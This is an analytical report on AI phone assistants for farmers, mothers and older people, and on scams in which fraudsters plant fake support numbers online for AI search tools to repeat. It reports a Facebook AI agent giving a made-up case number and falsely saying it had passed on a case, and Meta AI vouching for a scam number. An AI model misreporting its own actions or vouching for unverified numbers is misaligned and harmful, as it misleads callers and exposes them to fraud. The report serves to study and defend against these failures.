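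Repeating an important date or dose might make up for the lack of text and would give the caller time to write it down, but none of these experiments tested this. Repeating a wrong answer could also make the caller more likely to believe it, since the FTC's advisory group described older people coming to remember repeated false claims as true. The assistant could instead ask the caller to read back what she has written, which would catch a misheard number but not one the assistant got wrong.

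Jones and colleagues' results also suggest telling callers when an answer turns out to have been wrong. Phoning them with a correction would be awkward, because an unexpected call about a benefit deadline sounds like a scam. An operator that keeps records by phone number could instead give the correction the next time someone rings from that number. On a shared landline, though, the correction might reach the wrong person and reveal what someone else in the household had asked.

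## What services already running by phone have recorded

Operators of working phone services can see what goes wrong with real callers, whereas researchers in the trust experiments chose which answers would be wrong. But most of what the operators publish is usage counts, such as the number of people reached, or technical tests of the software, often on simulated calls. They rarely publish measurements of harm, such as crops lost or benefits missed because of a wrong answer.

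### India's national farm line

Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's AI assistant for farmers, opened in Hindi and English on February 17, 2026. The agriculture minister said farmers could get all the information they needed with a single call, according to News On AIR's *Union Agriculture Minister Launches farmers’ digital companion ‘Bharat Vistaar’* (2026). Tech Observer reported that farmers without a smartphone dial 155261 and that the government set aside 1.5 billion rupees for the platform. The assistant covers crops, weather, market prices and ten central government schemes, including income support, crop insurance and farm credit.

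The published figures give little indication of how many people use the phone line. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), published by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, lists more than 140 million connected farmers as an impact, but it also puts the number of land-owning farmers in India at 110 million. Even if the larger figure includes tenants, it looks like a count of the people the platform could serve rather than those who have called it.

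In August 2026 the government told parliament that AI-powered weather advisories were reaching 52.8 million farmers. That figure is for a different service and doesn't include calls to 155261. The government had not yet comprehensively assessed how its AI services affect farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). Without call counts or an evaluation, nobody outside the government can tell whether the line gives good advice or how often it fails to understand a caller.

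The service is expanding anyway. The state of Telangana signed an agreement to join on November 12, 2026, the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy reported the next day. The state will first get the existing national voice service in Telugu. Officials plan to add the state's own schemes and farming circulars in stages over the following six months to a year. In the meantime, a farmer may be able to ask about a state subsidy that the assistant has no information on. The assistant would need to tell him so, because a confident answer based on a similar national scheme could send him to the wrong office.

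### What the builders of farm assistants had to fix

Smaller projects have published more about their failures. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five prototype assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Teams built them between late 2023 and early 2025 under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which the Gates Foundation funded. Some farmers used WhatsApp or an app, but the teams found phone lines indispensable for reaching women, older people and others with little digital experience.

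Suppose a farmer in Kenya asks in Swahili when to plant beans. The system recognizes her speech, translates the question into English, fetches a weather forecast and finds planting advice in a library of documents. It then translates its answer into Swahili, and she hears it five to eight seconds after she finished speaking. Delay was a persistent problem. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under 10 seconds, so its callers must have waited about four minutes before. A caller who has never used such a service might reasonably think the line has dropped after even ten seconds of silence.

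Most of the teams let their assistants draw only on documents that staff had vetted, such as manuals from research institutes. Qualified people had to find, check and update dozens of sources, and in some projects more than 100. Collis and colleagues warn that using vetted documents does not make an assistant fully safe, because the software can retrieve the wrong passage and the language model can still produce false statements.

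Agronomists also graded several language models' answers to 114 questions, some of which farmers had asked. They rated all the models very highly and found no significant differences between them. But the models received the questions as correct English text, so the test didn't cover errors that speech recognition and translation could add. The agronomists also had trouble writing questions with a single right answer. For example, how much fertilizer a field needs depends on what grew there before and how much the farmer has already applied, and a caller may not think to mention either.

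A survey firm, 60 Decibels, interviewed more than 800 users of the five assistants and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the service. The percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 0 to 6 averaged 60, compared with 40 for other digital farm services in Bihar and 26 for those in Kenya. Women gave higher scores than men.

A third of the farmers said the information wasn't easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. About 30% of the people interviewed had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, which is far from typical of small farmers. Half of those who hadn't acted on the advice said they lacked the money or supplies. The project had not yet measured any effect on yields or incomes, and satisfied farmers may have received bad advice without knowing it yet.

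*Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes how a startup called Farm Vaidya built a voice agent for Telugu-speaking farmers in southeast India. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centers, published the account. Early versions of the agent sometimes gave incomplete answers or wrong dosages, or skipped a clarifying question that a crop scientist would have asked. The developers restricted the agent to advice from universities and government, and rewrote its instructions so that it would ask the farmer questions before answering. They also went from village to village collecting more than 5,000 local names for crops and pests that no dataset contained.

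The clarifying questions matter because the wrong pesticide dose can destroy a crop. But Babu and Ramadugo don't report how often the agent gave a wrong dose before or after these changes, and one of them runs the company. The field trials covered more than 5,000 minutes of conversation in Telugu and Tamil. If calls averaged five minutes, that would be about 1,000 calls, enough to find common faults but not to rule out rare, serious ones.

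In both projects, experts vetted documents, graded answers and corrected the software before or after the calls. Neither account describes a rule for transferring a farmer to a human adviser during a call.

### From a misheard word to wrong advice

In Hindi, "mushroom" may be pronounced "mushraum", which one of the AIEP systems transcribed as "machchharon". The translation software correctly rendered that as "mosquitoes", so the assistant searched its library for the wrong subject and could have given a mushroom farmer in Bihar advice about insects. Collis and colleagues report a similar problem with paddy rice, which people spell "dhaan" or "dhan". Two of the best translation systems confused some of these spellings with a word meaning "money".

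Later steps could not easily catch such a mistake, because the language model received a clear question about mosquitoes and the library contained sound advice on them. The answer could be useless to the caller even if every document was accurate. A caller would probably notice an answer about the wrong subject, but would be less likely to notice a dose calculated from a misheard number. Experiments have found that errors are harder to spot in speech than on a static page.

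The usual measure of recognition is the word error rate: the number of words wrongly substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number actually spoken. Reported rates are 0.21 for speakers with dementia and about 0.08 for other speakers. The gap sounds modest, but it grows with the length of the request. If each word had the same chance of being wrong, and an error in one word made no other error more likely, the chance of getting all eight words of a request right would be:

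speakers with dementia: (1 − 0.21)^8 = 0.79^8 ≈ 0.15

other speakers: (1 − 0.08)^8 = 0.92^8 ≈ 0.51

The software would therefore transcribe about 15% of such requests perfectly for people with dementia and 51% for other people.

Errors tend to cluster, such as when a lorry passes or the line breaks up, so more requests come through intact than if errors were spread evenly. In the extreme case, a word error rate of 0.21 could mean that 21% of requests came out as complete gibberish and the other 79% were perfect. The rate also counts added words, so it isn't strictly the chance of getting a given word wrong. And because it is an average, it may hide large differences between people, with the software transcribing one person's speech well and barely recognising another's.

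A phone service can answer a request correctly even when it mishears some of the words. The word error rate counts a missed "please", which is harmless, the same as a missed "not", which can reverse the meaning. A project in India shows how misleading this rate can be.

### Filling in a form by speech

Many Indian women who qualify for health programs can't read the enrollment forms, so health workers sign them up one at a time. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a phone agent that asks the questions aloud in Hindi and fills in the form. The developers are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, a charity that runs health programs by mobile phone, to enroll low-income mothers in care before and after birth.

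Their published results come from simulated calls, not the pilot. Five Hindi-speaking women recorded the answers of five invented callers in quiet conditions, with background noise, at a different distance from the microphone, and at a faster or slower pace. The researchers combined 380 recordings into 960 calls. They tested five speech recognizers, continued with three, and then measured the share of the form's fields that ended up correct.

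With Scribe v2, the recognizer that the researchers chose, most of the language models filled in about nine fields in ten correctly, even though its word error rate was 0.835. In the eight-word calculation, that rate would mean a perfect transcript less than once in a million requests. Every recognizer scored badly on this standard measure, which counts every difference in form as an error, even when the meaning is the same. When the researchers ignored differences that a language model judged equivalent in meaning or similar in sound, Scribe v2's rate fell to 0.062.

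Farm Vaidya's developers reported error rates of 50% or more for the open-source speech recognizers they tried on Telugu farmers. Some of those errors may have been spelling differences, but the developers found that in such cases the system could not understand the farmer.

Recognition errors still caused most of the mistakes in the forms. The table shows the share of correct fields for three of the eleven language models tested.

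| Language model | With perfect transcripts | With Scribe v2 | With Saaras v3 | With Nova-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 92.5% | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 93.0% | 91.6% | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.6% | 58.7% | 90.9% | 86.1% |

Dalmia and colleagues chose Gemini 3.5 Flash because it was nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was faster and cheaper. At 92.5% accuracy, a ten-question form would have an average of 0.75 fields wrong or missing. GLM-5.1 performed well with two of the speech recognizers but very poorly with the third, so operators need to retest the whole system after replacing any part of it.

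The calls were harder than ordinary ones because the researchers picked names and districts that are difficult to transcribe. But they were also easier, because the recorded women gave complete, well-formed answers, while real callers hesitate, correct themselves and answer a different question. No recording combined two difficulties, such as a noisy room and a distant microphone.

The agent uses simple rules, rather than a language model, to decide whether to accept an answer. For example, a phone number must have ten digits, and a child's date of birth must be in the past. If an answer fails, the agent asks again, up to a set number of times. If the caller still hasn't given a valid answer, the agent skips some questions, such as her name, but ends the call for others, including her district and whether she is pregnant.

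A woman from a district with an unusual name could lose her chance to enroll because the software kept getting the name wrong. She would not be recorded as having received wrong advice, and she might not appear in the records at all unless the operator counts abandoned calls and finds out who made them.

The form also asks for the last four digits of Aadhaar, India's national identity number. Callers can skip this question, but a service that asks for identity digits gets people used to giving them by phone. In both the Chicago and the Arizona mock scams, researchers asked for the last four digits of a Social Security number. A mother who calls a number from her clinic is much safer than someone who answers an unexpected call, but she may not see the difference the next time someone asks for her digits by phone.

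The form also includes a question about whether the caller is using the phone linked to the clinic. If she isn't, the agent asks for the linked number and accepts that she may not remember it. This avoids assuming that every caller has her own phone, but a relative who answers a shared phone could still learn about a pregnancy from a single reminder call later.

### A survey by phone, web and interviewer

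Spoken calls can bring in people who would otherwise drop out. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared ways of asking 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar the same ten questions. Of these women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education. The questions began with age and education and moved on to menstruation, contraception and who decides whether to have another child.

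| How the women took the survey | Women | Average share of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers | 60 | 46% |
| Web form, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Spoken questions on a web page | 45 | 68% |
| Phone call, neutral voice | 60 | 74% |
| Phone call, respectful and slower, with reminders that questions were optional | 45 | 83% |
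| The same, with local speech and sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

The low figure for interviews is surprising, since these women didn't need to read anything. Embarrassment is a likely reason. Maurya cites earlier research in which Indian women avoided talking about reproductive decisions because they feared social judgment and their husbands' control. Answering a voice on the phone may be easier than answering a local volunteer, although a husband or mother-in-law could still listen to the call.

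The study was not randomized. Each of 21 volunteers recruited 15 women and used one method with all of them, so a good volunteer or a more talkative village could raise a method's score. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers who used the same method, but with three or four volunteers per method, only a large difference would have been detectable. The increase from 83% to 89% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

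The survey also counted answers without checking whether they were true, so a woman who said yes to every question just to end the call would score 100%.

Nobody told the women, or the community health workers who helped design the calls, that the voice was AI. Maurya explained that introducing AI to people with little experience of it might have needed extra training to avoid confusion. Some women may have answered more freely because they believed a sympathetic person was listening, which makes the result harder to apply to an assistant that identifies itself as AI. Maurya plans to compare calls with and without disclosure.

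The features that seemed to keep women talking, such as a familiar accent, respectful forms of address and a murmured "I understand", would also help a fraudster and cost very little to add. An operator that uses them when asking about contraception therefore has a strong reason to say plainly who is calling and that the voice is AI.

### Calls to older people

Some services phone older people, who then don't need to find a number to call. Madrid's PALOMA has made over 5,000 calls, which led to over 2,000 conversations (roughly two in five calls) and 646 requests for follow-up (up to about a third of conversations). Finland's Aapo and CareCall, from the South Korean technology company Naver, also phone older people.

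PALOMA's figures count usage, although the last comes closer to showing a benefit, because each request may have come from someone who needed help and had not asked for it. To judge the service, Madrid would also need to know how many requests its staff dealt with, how long people waited, and how many people told the assistant about a problem that it failed to pass on. The people who didn't answer their calls could include some of those most in need, or simply people who have learned not to pick up for strangers.

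In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a spoken assistant with 80 older adults, who completed 473 sessions on a tablet over three days. When the assistant departed from its plan, it usually left out required parts of a session rather than straying into forbidden topics. An assistant making welfare calls might similarly skip a question about falls or medicines, and the transcript would still read as a pleasant chat.

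The researchers had set this assistant to wait for three seconds of silence before replying, to allow for older people's slower speech and longer pauses. An operator can make the same change on a phone line, though it adds three seconds to the wait for every reply.

Viranda and colleagues found that participants were generally more comfortable letting the assistant use their personal information than letting it share that information with clinicians or caregivers. This complicates any service meant to alert a human. Someone may tell the assistant that she has stopped eating properly because she assumes her daughter won't hear about it. Comfort also varied with the type of information and who would receive it, so asking for consent once, on the first call, is unlikely to be enough. The assistant could ask "May I tell the care team about this?" when the subject comes up, provided the operator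 has already decided what to do if a person in danger says no.

Restricting these calls could also deprive people of offers they would accept. When an AI agent in the United States phoned people about cancer screening, 18.2% of Spanish speakers opted in, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. A ban on automated health calls would have prevented both groups from receiving that offer.

Both groups received AI calls, so the comparison can't show how many people would have agreed to screening if a Spanish-speaking nurse had phoned. The groups may also have differed in how many people had already been offered screening, and some who agreed may not have completed the test. Even so, a clinic with too few Spanish-speaking staff may have to choose between an AI call and no call.

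### Reading back and handing over

The errors these projects recorded suggest two safeguards that work on any phone. The assistant can hand the call over to a person, and it can repeat what it has understood and wait for the caller to confirm or correct it, which is called read-back.

FormBharo's automatic checks reject a nine-digit phone number but accept a ten-digit number with a wrong digit. Only the caller could catch that mistake, and only if she heard the number read back. Dalmia and colleagues nevertheless graded the agent's replies partly on whether they avoided repeating the caller's answer, presumably to keep calls short. In their ethical statement, they say that a larger rollout would need ways to confirm or correct what the agent has recorded.

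Whether reading a question back exposes a mistake depends on which version the assistant reads. If it had said "You're asking about mosquitoes", the mushroom grower could have corrected it. With paddy, the Hindi text may have been an acceptable spelling of the right word, with the mistake made in the translation into English. The Hindi text would then have sounded correct when read aloud. For the farmer to hear the word for money, the assistant would have to translate its English version of the question back into Hindi and read that instead.

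A similar problem arose in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. AIEP partners trained a recognizer on farmers' speech, and it was the best available at the time. But the system performed much worse once they added translation, possibly because the programs wrote accent marks differently. Gikuyu speakers could understand text that the translation software could not interpret correctly, so a read-back of the recognizer's text alone would not have revealed the problem either.

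Read-back takes time, and a caller who has to confirm every sentence may hang up. An operator could limit it to details that change the outcome, such as the crop, dose, date or phone number. Some people will say yes to be polite or because they didn't catch what the assistant said, and a person with dementia may not remember what they originally said. "Which crop did you mean, mushrooms or something else?" requires a fuller answer than "Is that right?" None of these projects compared calls with and without read-back, so the case for it rests on the kinds of errors they found.

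Callers can enter numbers on the keypad instead of relying on speech recognition. Dalmia and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which users preferred the keypad to poor speech recognition. They also cite a 2009 study in which people, whether or not they could read well, completed more tasks with a well-designed speech system than with the keypad. An assistant could take most answers by speech and ask for phone numbers on the keypad, especially after one failed attempt by speech.

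Handover to a person is most valuable at the point where FormBharo ends the call. If the software can't recognize a woman's district, it could transfer her to a health worker, or record her number and ask someone to call her back. Handover also makes sense when a caller asks about a pesticide dose that isn't in the documents, describes a symptom that might be an emergency, sounds distressed, or asks for a person.

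An assistant can hand a call to a person only if someone is available to take it. Collis and colleagues cite fewer than one government farm adviser for every 750 farmers in India. If each of 750 farmers phoned the assistant once a week and it handed over 5% of the calls, their adviser would get about 37 extra calls a week, or seven or eight each working day. That might be manageable. At 20%, the adviser would get 150 extra calls a week, and farmers would again face the long waits that the assistant was supposed to shorten. Better recognition therefore protects callers partly by keeping advisers available for those who need them.

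### How rarely anyone measures harm

None of these projects reports following a group of callers to find out how many acted on a wrong answer and what they lost as a result. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that wrong advice can do farmers substantial material harm, and say that partners are preparing rigorous studies of yields and livelihoods. Those studies would be valuable, but an average can hide harm. If 95 farmers each gained a little and 5 lost a crop, the average yield might still go up.

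Satisfaction surveys mostly reach people who got through and kept using the service, so they may miss a caller who hung up after a minute because the software couldn't follow their accent, and who never rang again. Operators already hold some of the evidence needed to identify such callers. They could count calls that end during a retry, phone numbers that appear only once, and unanswered requests for a human, then compare those counts by language and region.

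To measure harm itself, an operator could pick past calls at random, have an expert check the advice, and ask the callers what they did next. A farm service would need to wait until after the harvest. The sample would also have to be large. If reviewers followed up 1,000 calls and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

which means that a harm rate of 3 in 1,000 would leave no trace in such a sample about one time in twenty. On a line that took a million calls a year, that rate would mean 3,000 people harmed.

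The follow-up would also need a comparison group, because a farmer who can't reach an assistant may guess the dose or ask the shop that sells the pesticide, and either could turn out worse than the AI's answer. Telangana's rollout is gradual, so officials could choose at random which districts hear about the Telugu phone line first, then compare crop losses and missed subsidy deadlines there with those in districts that hear about it a season later.

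## Reported cases of wrong numbers and false identities

The standard defense against voice phishing is to hang up and call a number from a reliable source. This fails if the source supplies a fraudster's number. Since 2024, people have reported that AI tools gave them fraudsters' numbers or wrongly identified such numbers as genuine. Almost all of these cases involved tools used on a screen, but an assistant reached by telephone could make the same mistakes.

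### A chatbot vouches for a fake help line

In April 2024, Dave Gaudreau, a former member of Manitoba's legislature, had trouble moving his Facebook account to a new phone. His wife searched online and found what looked like a Facebook support number. According to CBC's *Winnipeg man caught in scam* (2024), Gaudreau checked the number before calling by asking Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook's Messenger app. It answered that the number was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number", but Facebook has no support number.

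The woman who answered got his account details and opened his Facebook account. She told him that hackers were watching every keystroke and that she could clear them out if he installed an app that gave her access to his phone. Heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* reports that the fraudsters then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card. His bank blocked the Bitcoin purchase, and PayPal refunded the $500. Meta told CBC that it could not verify the false answer and that its assistant sometimes gives incorrect information.

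Gaudreau had been suspicious and had checked with what appeared to be the company itself. In *Man caught in scam*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) argued that no amount of disclaimers will prevent this kind of misunderstanding when a company puts its name on a chatbot. Willison called the answer a hallucination, meaning that the AI made it up. Meta AI may instead have found the number on a web page, since fake Facebook help lines are an old problem. NPR (2017) found one in ordinary search results.

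### Numbers planted for AI search tools

In December 2025 the security firm Aurascape reported that fraudsters were planting false airline phone numbers where AI search tools would find them. They put the numbers on hacked government and university websites, and on sites where anyone can post. An AI tool that searches the web may read such a page and repeat the number, even if nobody has tampered with the tool.

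When Aurascape's researchers asked one assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them the number of a scam call center. It gave the same number for British Airways. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, also gave several false numbers for Emirates.

Aurascape sells security products to companies that use AI, but others have found similar cases. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI-generated summary that promoted a fake support number for Apple Pay. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that after a cruise customer fell for a false hotline number, Washington Post reporters found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines. Three Israeli researchers have detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo, according to Globes'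 *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). That figure counts targeted brands, not wrong answers or victims.

*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon tried to change flights with the airline Swiss for a group of six travelers in their 70s and 80s. The number on their tickets no longer worked, and she waited more than an hour in an online chat queue. She then called a number that Google displayed, and a man answered immediately. He emailed her a payment form with the airline's logo, which she signed. An unrelated company charged her card $4,500, but American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious. Couch-Friedman does not specify whether the number came from an AI summary or an ordinary search result.

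Hannon had started with the number on her own documents, as the usual advice recommends. In other cases, no genuine number existed. Someone in India who searched for customer care at the delivery service Swiggy Instamart reached a man who asked them to share their screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. An assistant therefore needs to be able to tell callers when a company has no phone line.

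Google told the Washington Post that AI Overviews generally direct people to official information and that it had removed the false examples. Madhyamam's *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews* reports that Google has also added safeguards against scams and advised people to check numbers with further searches. When Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer group, raised a separate case involving a scam email, Google replied that people can easily visit the links in an overview. A caller without the internet can't run another search or visit a link.

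The Israeli researchers also reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google classified such reports as outside the scope of its program that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a language model's answers vary between queries.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

That variation makes it hard to confirm that a problem has gone away. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity, one of the tools in Aurascape's tests, for the Emirates number, it declined to give one and recommended the airline's website. Perplexity may have fixed the problem, or the reporter may have been lucky. If a tool gave a scam number in 5% of its answers, the chance of ten tests in a row finding nothing wrong would be:

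0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Ten clean tests would therefore be more likely than not, even though one person in twenty was getting a fraudster's number.

The reported cases show that AI tools can give out fraudsters' numbers and that people have lost money by calling them. They can't show how often this happens, because people who get the right number have no reason to contact a newspaper. They also don't show that AI tools are worse than older search engines. Ovide (2024) found apparent impostors for Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase elsewhere in Google's results, and mentions a man who lost $100,000 after calling a false Coinbase number from a Google listing.

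*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven AI tools with 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. The tools gave a number 91% of the time, but only 64% of the numbers matched the company's customer service page.

The other 36% were not necessarily wrong or fraudulent. The hotel group IHG, for example, has several numbers, and Seer acknowledges that all of them may reach the company. The overall accuracy of 64% is also lower than the lowest accuracy Seer gives for any single tool, 68% for ChatGPT, so the two figures must measure different things.

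Seer also found that when a tool cited a page, the number it gave appeared on that page 93% of the time. The tools were mostly copying numbers rather than inventing them, so a caller's safety depends heavily on which pages a tool reads.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that publishes paid promotional articles on three Chinese websites. They asked nine AI tools shopping questions of the kind the articles targeted. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they traced each page's origin. The results show that planted text can reach AI answers on a large scale, but they don't give a rate for false phone numbers. Nearly all of the network's promotions for lesser-known clients were for ordinary goods and services, and the researchers excluded accounts that mainly advertised fake repair hotlines.

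Wrong numbers can also do harm without any fraud. The OECD incident record *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) reports that when a man in Britain asked WhatsApp's Meta AI for a train company's contact details, it gave him a private individual's number. An American man started getting voicemails about erratic drivers, apparently because Google's AI had given out his number as a police line (AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*), so the callers presumably thought they had told the police.

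### The same mistake by phone

Suppose a woman rings a phone-line assistant and asks for her bank's number. The assistant searches the web, finds a false number planted in a restaurant review and reads it out. On a screen, she might have noticed where the number came from, or seen the bank's own website further down. By phone she hears only the number, so she dials it. Warnings about unexpected calls don't help her, because she made this call herself.

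Only some steps in this example have been observed.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Fraudsters plant false numbers online | Observed by several research teams |
| AI search tools repeat the numbers | Observed on screens |
| People call the numbers and lose money | Reported by victims |
| A voice assistant connects someone to the wrong company | Reported for Siri |
| A phone-line assistant reads out a planted number | Inferred |
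| A caller is less likely to doubt a number she hears than one she reads | Inferred from experiments with general-knowledge answers |

The closest evidence comes from voice assistants on phones and smart speakers. The Better Business Bureau warned that Siri, Alexa and Google Home might dial scammers' numbers, according to Good Morning America's *Beware of asking your smart device to look up a phone number*. Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Amplifies BBB Warning About Using Smartphones* (2023) explains that an assistant may choose a fake number because it appears at the top of the search results. Walz, in *Using voice search?*, quotes someone who asked Siri for United Airlines' customer service and reached a different company. These assistants were simpler than current language models, which may be better at rejecting a suspicious page, but the tools in Aurascape's tests also used language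 models and still repeated the planted numbers.

A phone-line assistant can repeat a fraudulent number recently posted online only if it searches the web. 1-800-ChatGPT could not search the web when it opened, so it might have given a caller an outdated number but not one that a fraudster had posted the previous week. Adding search gives callers more current answers but exposes them to fraudulent ones.

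### A directory of checked numbers

An operator can reduce this risk by having staff compile a directory of genuine numbers and letting the assistant give out only those. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a similar rule for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. The developers count any phone number missing from the vetted text as an error. The chatbot also gives the number of India's National Consumer Helpline in every reply. Callers would soon tire of hearing that, but a telephone assistant could mention a helpline whenever someone asks about a disputed payment.

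The rule has to cover confirming numbers as well as giving them out. Gaudreau already had a number and wanted to know whether it was genuine. If a caller reads out a number that isn't in the directory, the assistant should say that it can't confirm the number. Even "I found no complaints about that number" could sound like approval.

No directory will include every plumber and dental practice. Perplexity's refusal to give the Emirates number was safe, but its suggestion to visit a website would be useless to someone without internet access. A phone-line assistant could instead suggest looking for the number on the back of a bank card or on a recent bill. Staff would also have to keep checking the directory, because genuine numbers go out of service, as Hannon discovered.

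The assistant could connect the call itself, so the caller doesn't have to write down and dial ten digits. But if the directory were wrong, she would reach the wrong person without having seen the number or had time to think about it.

### Posing as the assistant

A fraudster could impersonate a phone-line assistant by advertising a number that looks like the real one, setting up a fake support line for an AI company, or calling people with a spoofed caller ID that shows a public helpline's number. Criminals already use such methods to pose as other organizations, including Facebook and the FTC.

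None of the reported cases involves a phone-line assistant, and no documented example has been found of a criminal imitating 1-800-ChatGPT or Bharat-VISTAAR. This is only weak evidence that such imitation hasn't happened, because a victim might complain of a fake support call without mentioning AI, and the FBI would probably count the complaint as tech support fraud.

OpenAI's *AI phone support*, which covers the company's line for product questions, states that OpenAI "will never initiate a call or chat", so anyone who phones and claims to be from OpenAI is an impostor. OpenAI could reach more of the people who need this rule by including it in the greeting on 1-800-ChatGPT, which is a separate line. The rule wouldn't work for a service like Madrid's PALOMA, which has to phone people.

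OpenAI has two genuine phone lines, which makes a false one harder to spot. Its support line in the United States and Canada has an 888 number, and 1-800-ChatGPT has an 800 number, so an unfamiliar prefix doesn't prove that a line is fake.

Someone cheated by a fake ChatGPT can't report the fraud through OpenAI's support line, which also doesn't transfer callers to a person. OpenAI instead directs people to online forms and a chat window.

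### Whether the assistant knows who is calling

Operators can also be wrong about who is calling them. A caller can falsify the displayed number or pick up someone else's phone. This is a serious problem if the assistant remembers earlier calls or can open an account, but hardly matters for a question about rice.

OpenAI links conversations on 1-800-ChatGPT to the caller's number and doesn't currently let people unlink a phone number from an OpenAI account. If an assistant began a call by asking "How are you getting on with the new heart pills?", it could reveal an earlier caller's medication to someone else in the household, or to a stranger if the phone company had reissued the number. Storing calls under a number doesn't by itself reveal them to the next caller.

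OpenAI separates conversations on its support line from the caller's number and can't retrieve them later, although it may use recordings to train its models. This separation protects callers from someone posing as them by phone, but they can't get a copy of what they were told, and the assistant couldn't correct an earlier mistake the next time they called.

Recognizing the caller's voice isn't a safe way to confirm their identity. *Scamplified*, a Consumer Federation of America report (Winters, 2025), cites an FBI warning that criminals have used cloned voices to get into bank accounts.

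A PIN entered on the keypad works on any phone that can send tones and is hard for others in the room to overhear, but people forget PINs. The service could also hang up and call back on the number it has on file. This stops someone who is faking that number, because the real phone rings instead, but it doesn't stop a relative or carer who is holding the phone.

An operator could base the proof of identity it requires on what the caller asks for. A weather forecast needs no check, hearing about earlier calls could require a PIN, and changing an account would justify both a PIN and a callback.

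### Misuse of lines without accounts

OpenAI has banned the ChatGPT accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked it from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The group had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. The operator of a telephone assistant that requires no account can block only a phone number, and a criminal can get another one.

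A telephone assistant is not very useful for writing personalized scam messages in bulk. Winters got a chatbot to write 30 such messages and found it easy to extend the list to 100. A fraudster who got them from 1-800-ChatGPT would have to copy each one down by hand before the free minutes ran out, so anyone planning fraud on that scale would use a computer.

Requiring accounts would therefore do little to stop criminals, and it would exclude many of the people the line is meant to serve. If one resident of a retirement home misused the line from a shared phone, blocking its number would also cut off everyone else who used that phone.

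### Assistants that can pay or act

An assistant that only talks can lose a caller's money only if the caller acts on what it says. If it can also make payments, it might send the money to a fraudster itself.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports tests by the firm Podqi, which asked three chatbots about roughly 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as fake shops, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. When chatbots showed a risky site, they recommended it 57% of the time and warned the shopper against it only 9% of the time. Podqi didn't test whether the chatbots would buy anything. But a caller who asked an assistant to order slippers wouldn't see the website, so she couldn't notice a strange address or a badly copied logo.

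An assistant can also claim to have acted when it hasn't. KIRO 7 reported on a man who was having trouble getting paid by Facebook and asked its AI agent whether it was really passing on his case. The agent said it was and gave him a case number, but later told him the number was fake. OpenAI warns users of its support line not to assume that a call has created a report. A caller would be safer with confirmation from outside the call, such as a letter from the company that received the payment or request.

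Winters argues that getting used to AI agents that can control their devices to complete tasks will leave people more exposed to tech support scams. These scams often depend on persuading someone to share their screen, and many agents require similar trust. Winters adds that fraudsters could also abuse the trust involved in Visa's plan to let agents make purchases with people's credit cards.

Winters argues this but doesn't test it by comparing people who use agents with people who don't. Winters notes that reported losses to tech support scams rose from about $924 million in 2023 to $1.46 billion in 2024, but few people were using agents then, so the increase must have had other causes. Gaudreau also gave a stranger access to his phone without having any such habit.

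The argument is still plausible for phone lines. As with the identity digits on FormBharo's form, a caller who reads out her card number every week may hesitate less when an impostor asks for it. But an assistant that solves her problem might save her from searching for a help line and finding a false one. Researchers could test the argument by giving randomly chosen participants an agent for a few months, then placing mock tech support calls to everyone in the study.

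The simplest safeguard is to prevent the assistant from taking actions. According to DSIT, the UK's technology department, the British government's chat tool answers questions from official GOV.UK content and takes no actions for users. A phone line with the same limit couldn't transfer a caller's money, but it also couldn't fill in an application for someone who struggles with forms.

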